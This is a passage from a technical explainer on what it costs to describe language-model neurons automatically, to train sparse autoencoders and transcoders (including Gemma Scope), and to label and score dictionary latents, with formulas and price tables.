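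Several choices that used fewer tokens also improved the scores. Marking active tokens with braces worked better than listing every token beside its activation. One worked example in the prompt was better than several. Asking the explainer to reason step by step before answering lowered the scores. Choi and colleagues suspect that both extra examples and explicit reasoning make the candidates less varied.

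Transluce's finished catalog scores far higher than OpenAI's catalog of GPT-2 XL did. According to *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons*, only 1.7% of OpenAI's descriptions scored above 0.7. The most common scores in each layer were mostly near zero in OpenAI's results and near or above 0.5 in Transluce's. Some layers have two peaks in their scores, which suggests that some of their neurons are easy to describe and others form a separate, harder group.

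But some of the improvement comes from the simulator. On a sample of 100 neurons, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 with the fine-tuned simulator and 0.38 with an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct prompted to do the task, as in OpenAI's method. The lower figure is fairer to compare with OpenAI's average of 0.151, though the models and texts studied still differ.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested the catalog without a simulator. For 2,560 neurons, 80 from each layer, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't. A description passed if the first five produced higher activations on average. Transluce's descriptions passed 89.8% of the time, compared with 85.6% for descriptions that ordinary GPT-4o mini wrote in a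 single attempt from Transluce's exemplars.

This is a small improvement for a large difference in price. Making one attempt per description with the base model, without scoring, would cost about $320 for the whole catalog if the prompts were the same length. Transluce spent 66 times as much. However, the test is easy. A useless description would pass about half the time by chance, and a vague description can pass as easily as an exact one, so the test probably misses much of what better descriptions add. Gur-Arieh and colleagues themselves warn that a pass-or-fail threshold may oversimplify. Still, a lab that needs only a rough index of neurons could get most of what it needs for a few hundred dollars.

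### Compared with a human expert

Choi and colleagues also compared the explainer's descriptions with a human expert's. Four experts first described a few neurons each. The expert whose descriptions consistently scored highest, a co-author of the report, then described 100 randomly chosen neurons, one polarity each. This expert saw the same pool of exemplars as the explainer and could revise a description after checking its simulation score. The work took six hours, an average of about 3.6 minutes and three attempts per neuron.

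On excerpts that neither the human describers nor the automated method had used before, the human descriptions scored 0.55 on average and the automated ones 0.61. The automated description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. The two sets of scores were positively correlated, which suggests that some neurons are harder to describe than others.

The fine-tuned simulator might favor the automated descriptions, because it was trained on descriptions that a similar explainer wrote. With the prompted 70B simulator, the automated descriptions averaged 0.38 and the expert's 0.34, and the automated description scored higher for 65 neurons. This advantage was smaller but still statistically significant. The explainer also made 25 attempts at each neuron, while the expert made three. The result therefore compares many cheap attempts with a few expensive ones, and doesn't show that GPT-4o mini describes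 a neuron better than an expert in a single attempt.

Even so, a person couldn't have made this catalog. At 3.6 minutes each, 917,504 descriptions would take about 55,000 hours, or more than 27 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. Describing a neuron's two polarities together might save time, since they are often related, but even half the total would be almost 14 years. To match Transluce's price of 2.3 cents per description, the expert would have to work for about 38 cents an hour.

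### Where the descriptions fall short

The main limitation of the descriptions is that they cover only the text on which a neuron is most active. The explainer is given only excerpts of that text, which also make up 20 of the 25 excerpts used to choose a description. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't represent the neuron's full behavior. Neurons often influence an answer when they are only moderately active, and the catalog may then identify the right neuron but describe something it does in other contexts.

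Later work supports this concern. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split a neuron's weights into parts that each relate to a small set of words, describe each part, and merge the results into one description per polarity. They compared their descriptions with Transluce's for 150 neurons from three layers, using a language model to judge which description better explained a given excerpt. Their method's lead was largest on excerpts that ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, where it won 63% to 69% of the comparisons.

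Their method isn't obviously cheaper. It combines the descriptions of 50 parts per neuron, 25 from each of two weight vectors. That makes 22.9 million partial descriptions for the whole model, the same as the number of Transluce's candidates. The lab wouldn't have to pay for simulation, but it would have to compute the parts first.

A lab could also keep Transluce's pipeline but include excerpts from lower in the activation range. Choi and colleagues say this would be an easy change. With the same number of excerpts per prompt, it shouldn't cost much more, although the more varied behavior might be harder to sum up in one short line.

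The second limitation is that the simulator is a trained network, and during fine-tuning it can learn links between wording and activations that make no sense to people. Best-of-25 sampling makes this worse because it selects the wording that the simulator scores highest. A description could therefore get a high score and still be unclear to a human reader. The results with the prompted simulator are somewhat reassuring, but that simulator is also a language model. The human expert's scores don't rule out the problem either, since the expert was revising descriptions to raise their scores from the same simulator. Choi and colleagues suggest collecting the activations that people would predict from a description and training the simulator to match them. That would bring back the cost of human labor, but only for a sample of neurons.

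A smaller concern is that the winning candidate's score may be partly luck, since the pipeline picks the candidate that scores best on one set of excerpts. The team checked this on 100 neurons, and scores on new excerpts were only 0.04 lower on average. It didn't check the whole catalog because that would have taken 116 GPU hours, or about $208 at the rate on its bill.

The descriptions also leave out how a neuron affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on text about business competition but makes the model more likely to write about war. The feature may represent phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which a description based only on the input would miss. To test whether descriptions capture this effect, they raised a neuron's activation, let the model write, and asked a judge to match the description to the resulting text.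 Transluce's descriptions did worse on this test than descriptions based on the words a neuron promotes.

Finding those words takes very little compute. One of the methods needs only one matrix multiplication per neuron and no exemplars. Its descriptions were less accurate than Transluce's about what activates Llama's neurons (a pass rate of 71.2% versus 89.8%), so it would work better as a supplement than as a replacement. But its descriptions may be the more useful half of the entry for someone who wants to change a model's behavior by turning neurons up or down.

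## What does a sparse dictionary cost before anything is labeled?

Transluce didn't have to pay to create the neurons it described, because Meta had already trained them as part of Llama. A lab that describes latents must first train a dictionary to produce them. Renting the computing power to train one large dictionary costs a few hundred dollars. Google DeepMind trained more than 2,000 dictionaries for Gemma Scope, which would cost an outside lab roughly $110,000 to $550,000, not including the cost of descriptions.

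The lab runs the language model over billions of tokens to produce activations, stores them or regenerates them for each new dictionary, and then trains the dictionaries. The cost of training is easy to calculate, but the other two costs depend heavily on how many dictionaries use the same activations.

### The arithmetic of one dictionary

An SAE that reads activations of size *n* and has *M* latents contains two weight matrices, one to encode and one to decode. Each has *n* × *M* entries, so there are 2*nM* weights, ignoring the small offsets. Passing one token through the SAE uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working backward to find out how each weight should change takes about four more. Training therefore takes 6 × 2*nM* operations per token:

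$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 12\,n\,M$$

Doubling the width doubles the cost, and so does doubling the amount of text. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses the same rule and adds the cost of running the language model, which is about two operations per parameter for each token. For a model with *N* parameters and one dictionary at each of *L* layers, trained on *D* tokens, the total is

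$$C \approx (2N + 12\,n\,M\,L)\,D$$

The paper calculates this for a model with 7.6 billion parameters and 28 layers, using 380 million tokens of training text. Dictionaries with about 8,000 latents per layer take 9.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and dictionaries four times as wide take 2.1 × 10<sup>19</sup>. The total only roughly doubles because running the model takes the same number of operations in both cases, about 61% of the smaller total and 28% of the larger one. These shares are large even though a single pass through the model supplies the activations for all 28 dictionaries.

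Gemma Scope provides a way to check the formula. Lieberum and colleagues report that one training batch for a dictionary with 131,072 latents took 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI hardware. Batches had 4,096 activation vectors. If the example is for Gemma 2 9B, whose residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, the formula gives

$$12 \times 3{,}584 \times 131{,}072 \times 4{,}096 \approx 2.3 \times 10^{13}$$

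operations per batch, or 513 trillion per second. Eight TPUv3 chips have a combined peak of about 984 trillion per second, so they were running at 52% of their peak speed. The team's own figure is 50.8%, which is close enough to trust the formula for rough estimates.

DeepMind trained dictionaries of this width on 8 billion tokens, or about 1.95 million batches. At 45 milliseconds per batch, one full run takes 24.4 hours on eight chips and uses 4.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. It costs about $390 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. On A100s running at 40% of peak speed, the same run takes 100 GPU-hours and costs about $180 at Transluce's $1.79 per hour.

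Small teams may not reach that speed. The *Transcoder Adapters* project trained its dictionaries for the 7-billion-parameter model in four and a half days on two A100s. Its more elaborate recipe needed an estimated 4.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, so the GPUs ran at about 20% of their peak speed. A team with similar code would pay twice as much as the cost estimates here suggest.

### The bill for Gemma Scope

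Lieberum and colleagues say the whole project used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. In the release announcement, they put it at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute a larger model used to generate some of Gemma 2 9B's training targets. The two figures are consistent. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Gemma 2 9B trained on 8 trillion tokens, which works out to 4.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and 15% of that is 6.7 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

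The formula gives nearly the same total. DeepMind trained the narrowest dictionaries on 4 billion tokens, those with a million latents on 16 billion and all others on 8 billion. Training every dictionary once would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The release has an average of about 4.6 versions of each dictionary, at different levels of sparsity, which brings the total to 5.6 × 10<sup>22</sup>, or 18% of GPT-3's training compute. The released dictionaries therefore account for most of the reported compute, and failed runs and early experiments either used little compute or aren't in the reported total.

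The six dictionaries with a million latents make up 1.4% of the suite's 431 dictionaries but used about 30% of the training compute, assuming all widths have the same number of versions. Each is 64 times as wide as the narrowest dictionaries and was trained on four times as much text, so it took 256 times as much compute to train as one of the narrowest at the same place in the model.

DeepMind hasn't published a price, and its internal costs are probably lower than what an outside lab would pay. This table converts 6.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations into dollars for three kinds of chip. The TPU speed comes from the 45-millisecond batch, and the GPU speeds are 40% of peak. All the prices are assumptions, though $1.79 is the rate on Transluce's bill.

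| Chip | Operations per second | Chip-hours | Price per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPUv3 | 64 trillion | 273,000 | $2.00 | $546,000 |
| A100 | 125 trillion | 140,000 | $1.79 | $251,000 |
| H100 | 396 trillion | 44,000 | $2.50 | $110,000 |

The TPUv3 row is closest to what DeepMind did, although it trained some of the widest dictionaries on newer chips. A lab repeating the project today would probably pay closer to the total in the bottom row. These totals exclude salaries and storage, and storage adds a lot to the cost.

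### Why DeepMind filled 20 pebibytes of disk

A token of text takes up about two bytes. Its activation vector at one site in Gemma 2 9B takes up 14,336 bytes, because it has 3,584 numbers and DeepMind stored each in four bytes. The activations for 8 billion tokens at one site therefore fill about 100 tebibytes (TiB). Lieberum and colleagues put the total for every site and layer of the 2B and 9B models at about 17 pebibytes (PiB, each 1,024 TiB). Longer training runs, the 27B model and a margin of spare tokens raised the total to about 20 PiB.

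The team stored all this because running the model takes a lot of compute compared with training any one dictionary. Producing 8 billion tokens of activations from Gemma 2 9B takes about 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, over three times as many as training a 131K dictionary on them and 26 times as many as training a 16K dictionary. Running the model separately for every released 9B dictionary, stopping each time at the layer needed, would have taken around 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, more than the whole project used. By storing the activations, DeepMind could run the model once and use the results for hundreds of dictionaries.

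Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They don't publish the prices they used, but we can test the claim with rough ones. Regenerating the activations for 8 billion tokens, enough for one dictionary on the 9B model, takes about 330 A100-hours, or $590. Hard drives that cost $15 per terabyte and last five years would hold the same 100 TiB of activations for about 90 cents a day. Storage would then cost $9 for 10 days, which is 65 times cheaper than regeneration, or $90 for 100 days, which is 6.5 times cheaper. Electricity, servers and backup copies would add to the storage cost, but the claim seems plausible for a company that owns its disks.

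It doesn't hold for a lab that rents storage at ordinary cloud prices. At an assumed $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing 100 TiB for 10 days costs about $730, which is more than regenerating the activations would cost. Storing all 20 PiB would cost about $450,000 a month, so after a month or two the storage could cost more than the training.

The calculation also changes if the team knows exactly which dictionaries it wants, because it could then train them all during one pass through the model and throw the activations away. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge this, but wanted to be able to vary the sparsity and retrain SAEs whenever they liked.

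Disks have to be fast as well as large, because an SAE is so small that it processes a batch almost as soon as the data arrives. Training one on Gemma 2 9B requires reading more than a gibibyte per second, and training several at once multiplies the demand. DeepMind built servers that read each batch from disk once and passed it to every training job on the same site and layer.

Academic teams usually can't store all the activations, so Llama Scope generated them during training. The language model fills a temporary buffer, the SAE trains on randomly chosen entries until it has used half of them, and the model refills the buffer. This lets a team train an SAE for an 8-billion-parameter model on one A100 without a large disk. But the model has to produce the same activations again for each new dictionary width at the same site. For Llama-3.1-8B, producing them takes about two and a half times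 as much compute as training a 131K dictionary, and ten times as much as training a 32K one.

### Gemma Scope 2 and dictionaries that span layers

The second release required about five times as much storage as the first. McDougall and colleagues report storing approximately 110 petabytes and training over 1 trillion parameters in total, compared with 20 PiB (22.5 petabytes) and hundreds of billions of parameters for the first. The parameter total may be conservative, because each single-layer dictionary has 2*nM* weights, and by that formula the base models' dictionaries have about 1.4 trillion weights at just one level of sparsity.

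The compute probably grew too. If the team trained each width on as many tokens as before, training the base models' single-layer dictionaries at two levels of sparsity would take about 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. That is roughly twice the compute of the entire first release and would cost between $230,000 and $1.2 million at the prices in the table. The estimate leaves out the chat versions, the extra dictionaries at four layers of each model, a second set of transcoders and everything that spans several layers.

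Dictionaries that span layers are a much harder problem. An ordinary transcoder covers a single MLP block. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from one layer but helps predict the outputs of that layer and every later one, so it needs a separate output direction for each. With *L* layers and the same number of latents in each, the number of decoder matrices is

$$L + (L-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

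For the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B, this comes to 351 decoder matrices instead of 26. Doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of matrices, and also the compute if the hardware multiplies every entry of every matrix.

McDougall and colleagues aimed for 50 to 150 active latents per token in multi-layer dictionaries with hundreds of thousands of latents, so most of the multiplications in a dense computation would be by zero. They used sparse kernels, low-level programs that skip the inactive latents, and report that the effective compute then grows only in proportion to the number of layers. But the skipped weights still have to be in memory, because a different set of latents is active on the next token. The team had to split the decoders across many devices. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For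 the larger models, their multi-layer dictionaries cover just four layers.

The team also built each multi-layer dictionary from latents in finished single-layer dictionaries instead of starting from random weights. It allowed many latents to be active at first, then lowered the target number over 50,000 training steps. This reduced the total time because single-layer dictionaries train faster and are easier to spread across chips. In the example McDougall and colleagues plot, the latents' directions stayed fairly close to where they started, which suggests that single-layer training had already largely determined them.

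Outside teams can now afford to train smaller cross-layer transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training them, describes one for Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 latents per layer. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, which costs about $340 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. By the formula above, this transcoder has around 20 billion weights, compared with about one billion in the model itself. The cost was low partly because the training text was only 300 million tokens long.

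### What one GPU can do

Training a transcoder with 32,768 latents for one layer of Gemma 3 4B on a billion tokens takes about 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations by the formula, most of them for running the model. This would take a little over six hours on one H100 and cost about $16, at the speed and price in the table above. Training transcoders for all 34 layers would take about 4.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations if they shared a single pass through the model, or about 30 GPU-hours and roughly $75.

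A small lab can afford one dictionary, or even a modest one for each layer. It can't easily afford a suite like Gemma Scope, which covers three sites per layer, two or more widths and several levels of sparsity, with each dictionary trained on billions of tokens. DeepMind made all these versions because it didn't know what other researchers would need. A team with one question can usually choose a single width and sparsity.

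Training also rarely works the first time. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) used about 800 hours on B200s, a newer and faster GPU, to train its transcoders, including debugging. At an assumed $5 per hour, that is about $4,000, which a funded project can still manage but is far more than the price of a single successful run.

### Cheaper training and what it gives up

The easiest way to save money is to make the dictionary narrower, and some evidence suggests that this loses less than the drop in latent count implies. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained transcoders of several widths at one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the latents that had a close match in a second training run. The dictionary with 32,000 latents had 9,800 matched latents, and the one with a million had 22,000. On the same amount of text, the wider dictionary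 costs about 32 times as much to train but has only 2.2 times as many matched latents. Wide dictionaries do reconstruct activations better, and some of their unmatched latents may be useful, so the narrow one isn't always the better choice.

Training cost also falls in proportion to the amount of text used. Recent academic projects often train on 250 million to 1 billion tokens, compared with DeepMind's 4 to 16 billion. Training on 250 million tokens costs 1/32 as much as training on 8 billion, but the dictionary is likely to lose some rare latents. A concept that appears once in 10 million tokens would occur 800 times in 8 billion tokens but only 25 times in 250 million, which may not be enough to learn a good direction for it.

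*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) makes the encoder smaller. In its design, KronSAE, the encoder computes small groups of intermediate values and combines them in pairs, so that a latent can be active only if both values in its pair are. For example, four values of one kind and four of another give 16 latents from eight encoder directions. This cut the encoder's compute by more than 40%, while the share of variation in the activations that the SAE explained fell by less than 1%. The latents also got better detection and fuzzing scores than ordinary ones. But the encoder accounts for only half the compute in the formula above, so the reduction for the whole training run is closer to 20% unless the decoder already skips inactive latents. The experiments used models of about 2 billion parameters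 or fewer.

A short end-to-end fine-tune also improves quality with little extra compute. Ordinary training teaches an SAE to reconstruct activations, whether or not the details it preserves affect the model's predictions. End-to-end training inserts the reconstruction into the model and penalizes changes in its predictions, which requires running the model forward and backward at every step. *Transcoder Adapters* reports that losses of this kind roughly tripled the compute needed for training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, argues that a short fine-tune is enough. The experiments used ordinary training for 475 million tokens and added the prediction penalty only for the last 25 million, or 5% of the total. McDougall and colleagues used this method for a few of their dictionaries.

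The larger savings in compute come from sharing dictionaries between layers. Neighboring layers have similar residual streams, so *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) trained one dictionary for each group of similar layers. For Pythia 1B, a small open model, six dictionaries covered 15 layers. Across three Pythia models, the method reduced total compute, including the compute for running the model, by 42% to 54%. Unexplained variation rose by about 1.5 percentage points, and the damage to the model's predictions also rose slightly. Given the same compute, shared dictionaries did better than a smaller separate dictionary for every layer. They also leave fewer latents to label, and those latents were about as easy to describe, according to automated scores. However, Pythia 1B was the largest model tested, and all the dictionaries were for the residual stream. MLP outputs may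 not be similar enough between layers for this to work.

Transferring a dictionary from one model to another can also reduce training compute. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) learned a linear map between the activations of a small model and a larger one from the same family, and used it to convert the small model's SAE. Before further training, the converted SAE was poor. It left 42% of the variation in Gemma 2 9B's activations unexplained, compared with 21% for the original on Gemma 2 2B. But in tests on a 160-million-parameter model, an SAE that started this way reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less compute than one that started from random weights. This comparison includes the compute for learning the map but not for producing activations, and for narrow dictionaries the map may take more compute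 than it saves.

Adapting a dictionary from a base model to its chat version is easier because the two models are similar. McDougall and colleagues started all their chat dictionaries from the base versions and trained them further on the chat models' own responses. They report that this made training converge faster, and it lets researchers compare the same latent in both models.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) takes sharing furthest by using a single SAE for several unrelated models. Small adapters convert each model's activations to and from a common space, where Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 share one dictionary of 32,768 latents. A fifth model, OLMo, could use the dictionary through its own adapter even though the SAE had never been trained on OLMo's activations. The shared SAE kept 93.8% to 98.8% of the benefit of separately trained SAEs.

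That percentage makes the drop in quality look smaller than it is, because it measures each SAE against replacing the activations with zeros, which severely damages a model's predictions. Suppose zeros raise the model's loss by 10 and a separately trained SAE raises it by 0.1. A shared SAE that keeps 95% of the separate SAE's improvement over zeros would raise it by about 0.6, six times as much. The paper reports that the shared SAE raised the loss more than the separate ones did. A lab could reasonably accept this for a rough index of concepts across several models, but probably not for a careful study of how one of them computes an answer.

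## What does it cost to label dictionary latents by the million?

A lab that already has a dictionary can describe a million of its latents for a few hundred dollars if it uses an inexpensive explainer and makes one attempt per latent. A fairly thorough test of those descriptions adds about $12,600 per million latents with the cheaper kinds of score, and simulation can cost over ten times as much. Many public labels have no score, probably partly because of the price.

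### From 10 million tokens to one description

Most of the published prices come from EleutherAI's pipeline. Paulo and colleagues first ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and its SAEs and recorded where each latent fired. For Gemma 2 9B with a 131K dictionary at each of its 42 layers, or 5.5 million latents in total, this step takes about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. At the speed assumed earlier, that is a little over an hour on one A100 and costs about $2. Slow code and disk writes would raise the cost, but even $20 would be small.

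Next, the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct) receives 40 excerpts per latent, each 32 tokens long. Double angle brackets mark the tokens on which the latent fires, and a list after each excerpt gives their activations. The explainer writes one description, compared with Transluce's 25 candidates.

Short excerpts keep the prompt cheap, but they leave out the context needed to recognize patterns that depend on a longer passage. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to give poor descriptions of latents that activate on such patterns. Longer excerpts would mean either showing fewer of them or paying for a stronger explainer, so they left these latents for future work.

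The choice of excerpts affects quality but not price. Paulo and colleagues found that random excerpts from a latent's whole range of activations usually worked better than using only the strongest ones, as Transluce did. One latent fires most strongly on "buffer", meaning something that separates or protects. An explainer given only the top excerpts described just that meaning, and its description identified activating excerpts with 74% accuracy. With excerpts from the whole range, the explainer also detected "buff" and the television character Buffy, and accuracy rose to 93%.

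The wider sample can also make the explainer's description worse. For a latent about food and leftovers, the explainer wrote a clear description from the top excerpts, which scored 89% accuracy. From the wider sample, it wrote a vague one about prepositions and articles, which scored 54%, close to chance. On average, the wider sample had only a small advantage.

A more expensive explainer didn't help much either. Llama 70B's descriptions had a median fuzzing score of 0.76, compared with 0.75 for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human. Llama 8B's scored 0.70, and descriptions assigned to the wrong latents scored 0.51. Paulo and colleagues had tuned their prompts for Llama 70B, so Claude might do better with prompts tuned for it. Asking the explainer to reason step by step took much more compute and didn't improve the scores significantly.

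### The price of a million descriptions

In July 2024, EleutherAI published prices for an earlier version of the pipeline, which used about 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens per description. A million descriptions cost $160 with GPT-4o mini or $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first figure is easy to check at GPT-4o mini's prices of $0.15 and $0.60 per million tokens:

$$963.45 \times 0.15 + 29.90 \times 0.60 \approx 162$$

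The later paper gives $200 per million for the setup with 40 excerpts. This figure looks too low. Paulo and colleagues also list token counts and costs for scoring with Llama 70B, and these imply a price of about $0.34 per million tokens. The excerpts alone contain 40 × 32 = 1,280 tokens per latent, so a million latents should cost

$$1{,}280 \times 0.34 \approx \$435$$

before the explainer has read any instructions. If the instructions are as long as in the 2024 version (397 tokens), the total is about $580 with the output included. The lists of activations would add more.

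Paulo and colleagues don't show how they got $200. The excerpts and output would cost about $210 at GPT-4o mini's prices, so the researchers may have used a similar price for Llama from a cheaper provider, or they may have based the estimate on a shorter prompt. A lab planning a budget should probably allow $600 per million at the paper's token price, although the difference is small next to the cost of scoring.

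A second set of prices comes from Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*. They write the cost of one description as

$$P_{in}\,(T_{prompt} + T_{feature}) + P_{out}\,T_{out}$$

Here *P*<sub>in</sub> and *P*<sub>out</sub> are the prices per input and output token. *T*<sub>prompt</sub> counts the instructions and worked examples, which are the same for every latent, *T*<sub>feature</sub> counts the latent's own excerpts, and *T*<sub>out</sub> counts the tokens that the explainer writes. The team measured these for three kinds of prompt. The costs below are theirs, multiplied by a million:

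| Prompt | Fixed tokens | Excerpt tokens | Output tokens | GPT-4o mini, per million latents | GPT-4o, per million latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-activation pairs | 919 | 457 | 9 | $212 | $3,530 |
| Marked excerpts | 483 | 524 | 30 | $169 | $2,818 |
| Semantic regexes | 993 | 237 | 33 | $204 | $3,405 |

The first prompt follows OpenAI's old format, with a number beside every token, and the second follows EleutherAI's. The third asks for a description in a small formal language the team invented. For a latent that fires on times such as "5 p.m.", the explainer would write a field for the time followed by the exact symbol "p.m.".

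Boggust and colleagues put the cost of describing every latent in one set of GPT-2 Small dictionaries at $65 with GPT-4o mini. They don't say how many latents this covers, but their other figures imply 319,488. Each dictionary has 24,576 latents, and their sample of 130 latents, ten per layer, implies 13 dictionaries. At $0.0002043 per latent, the total is $65.27. The same count also reproduces their $1,088 figure for GPT-4o. GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, so the thirteenth dictionary presumably covers the residual stream after the last one.

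Marked excerpts, the cheapest of the three prompts, were also the most accurate at detection. On a 16K Gemma Scope dictionary for the 2B model, they scored 0.86 on average, compared with 0.78 for token-activation pairs. Using GPT-4o as the explainer costs about 17 times as much as using GPT-4o mini, but on GPT-2 the detection score for marked excerpts stayed at 0.86. The team changed the scoring model at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the explainer's effect, but the result agrees with EleutherAI's for Claude.

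Semantic regexes scored 0.79 at detection on the same Gemma dictionary. Their main advantage for a large catalog is consistency. Across repeated descriptions of the same latent from different excerpts, the regexes were identical 34% of the time, compared with 12% for token-activation pairs and 0% for marked excerpts. Dictionaries overlap a great deal, and duplicates are much easier to find if similar latents get the same label.

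The instructions and worked examples make up 48% to 81% of the input in these prompts. Boggust and colleagues assume the lab pays full price for them every time, so they call their figures an upper bound. Many providers discount repeated text, and a lab that runs its own model can process that text once and reuse the result.

### Why scoring costs more than writing

An explainer can describe a latent in one call, but scoring the description usefully takes many excerpts, including some on which the latent doesn't fire. Paulo and colleagues compared the cost of several scores with 100 excerpts per latent. They treat a description as a classifier that should separate text that activates the latent from text that doesn't.

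In detection, the scorer reads a description and five shuffled excerpts, then marks each excerpt 1 if it fits the description and 0 if it doesn't. If the description is about positions in American football, especially the tight end, an excerpt about a Patriots tight end should get a 1, and one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* should get a 0. The scorer doesn't have to find the exact token on which the latent fires.

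Fuzzing does test the tokens, because it marks tokens in each excerpt. For the football latent, a mark on "tight end" would be correct. In a sentence about offensive line coaches, marks on "about" and "men" would be wrong, even though the topic is football.

The embedding score uses a 400-million-parameter embedding model instead of a large language model. The model converts the description and each excerpt into vectors, and the score measures how reliably the activating excerpts are closer to the description than the non-activating ones. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. A 7-billion-parameter embedding model did no better in the team's tests.

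To see which scores agree with people, the team had human raters judge 81 descriptions against 700 excerpts in total, on a scale from "not related" to a full description of the activating tokens. This table shows the cost of each score and its rank correlation with the human ratings:

| Score | Input tokens per latent | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
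| Embedding | 4,000 | $50 | 0.32 |
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 104,900 to 496,900 | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |

All the prices except the one for embedding are for Llama 70B. The range for simulation covers two methods. The cheaper one gets every prediction from a single pass over the text, but it needs the model's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which providers of the leading closed models don't supply. In the other, the simulator writes its predictions token by token, which would cost $219,100 per 100,000 latents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about $2.19 each.

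Fuzzing therefore looks like the best value. It costs less than a fifth as much as the cheaper kind of simulation and agrees with people at least as well. The comparison used only 81 descriptions, so fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could be chance, but the embedding score is clearly worse. Paulo and colleagues suggest using embeddings to find obviously bad descriptions so that a lab can refine them.

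Scoring a million latents with both fuzzing and detection costs about $12,640. Describing them costs $200 by the paper's figure or about $600 by the estimate above, so scoring makes up at least 95% of the total. The team used 200 excerpts per latent in its own experiments, which would double the scoring cost to about $25,000.

A lab can reduce this cost by reusing the repeated instructions and examples, which make up 70% to 72% of the input tokens for these two scores. If reuse were free, the bill for 100 excerpts would fall from $12,640 to about $3,700 per million latents, still several times the cost of the descriptions. Using fewer excerpts also reduces the cost proportionally, but makes the scores noisier.

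EleutherAI's 2024 prices make scoring look much cheaper than it is because they cover only one five-excerpt prompt per latent. Detection or fuzzing with GPT-4o mini then costs $125 per million latents. The team used 70 excerpts for each score, which takes 14 such prompts and costs about $1,750 per million latents. EleutherAI's headline estimate of $8,500 to interpret 1.5 million latents with Claude also seems to include only one five-excerpt score per latent, since one description and one such score for each would cost about $8,900 at the listed prices.

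Simulation can be cheap. Transluce's small fine-tuned simulator scored 25 excerpts for about 0.02 cents, or 0.09 cents per 100. Fuzzing with a prompted Llama 70B costs 0.68 cents per 100, and its excerpts are shorter. A simulator for latents would first have to be trained and tested, but the savings over tens of millions of latents would probably cover that cost.

### What the cheap scores can miss

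A high score on one test doesn't guarantee a high score on another. The description of one latent in Gemma 2 9B, about URLs with query parameters, scores 0.97 on fuzzing because the scorer can easily tell marked links from other marked text. It scores only 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator has to predict which part of the URL activates the latent. Another description, about verbs that link a subject to more information, scores 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. It identifies the right kind of word but says too little about the context, and such verbs occur in almost any text. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score, which raises the cost.

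Random excerpts are also a weak test of whether a description is too broad, as they were for OpenAI's neuron descriptions. EleutherAI tried a stricter test that uses excerpts that activate similar latents as negative examples. This stricter test matters more for wide dictionaries because their latents are more specific.

Some latents can't be described well by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B write words related to reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple pattern. To compute an intervention score for such latents, they strengthen the latent while the model writes, then measure how much the resulting text helps another model guess the description. Latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test on average, so a low fuzzing score may mean that the explainer described what activates the latent instead of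 how the latent affects the output. The team doesn't give a price for intervention scoring, but the method requires generating new text for every latent.

The same pipeline gave neurons much lower scores than latents. Paulo and colleagues made the neurons sparser by counting only the 32 most active at each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, these neurons had a median fuzzing score of 0.55, barely above the 0.51 for random descriptions, while latents from the model's MLP dictionaries scored 0.79. This is evidence that latents are easier to describe, but the comparison favors them somewhat, because a yes-or-no test suits a latent that is usually off better than a neuron that is active to some degree on nearly every token.

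### Which Gemma Scope latents have labels?

EleutherAI published descriptions for three sets of Gemma 2 9B dictionaries: the 16K and 131K sets for the residual stream and the 16K set for MLP outputs. Across all 42 layers, these sets contain 6.9 million latents, or about 20% of the 33.9 million in the main release. The number of descriptions must be lower, because some latents never fired on the team's text.

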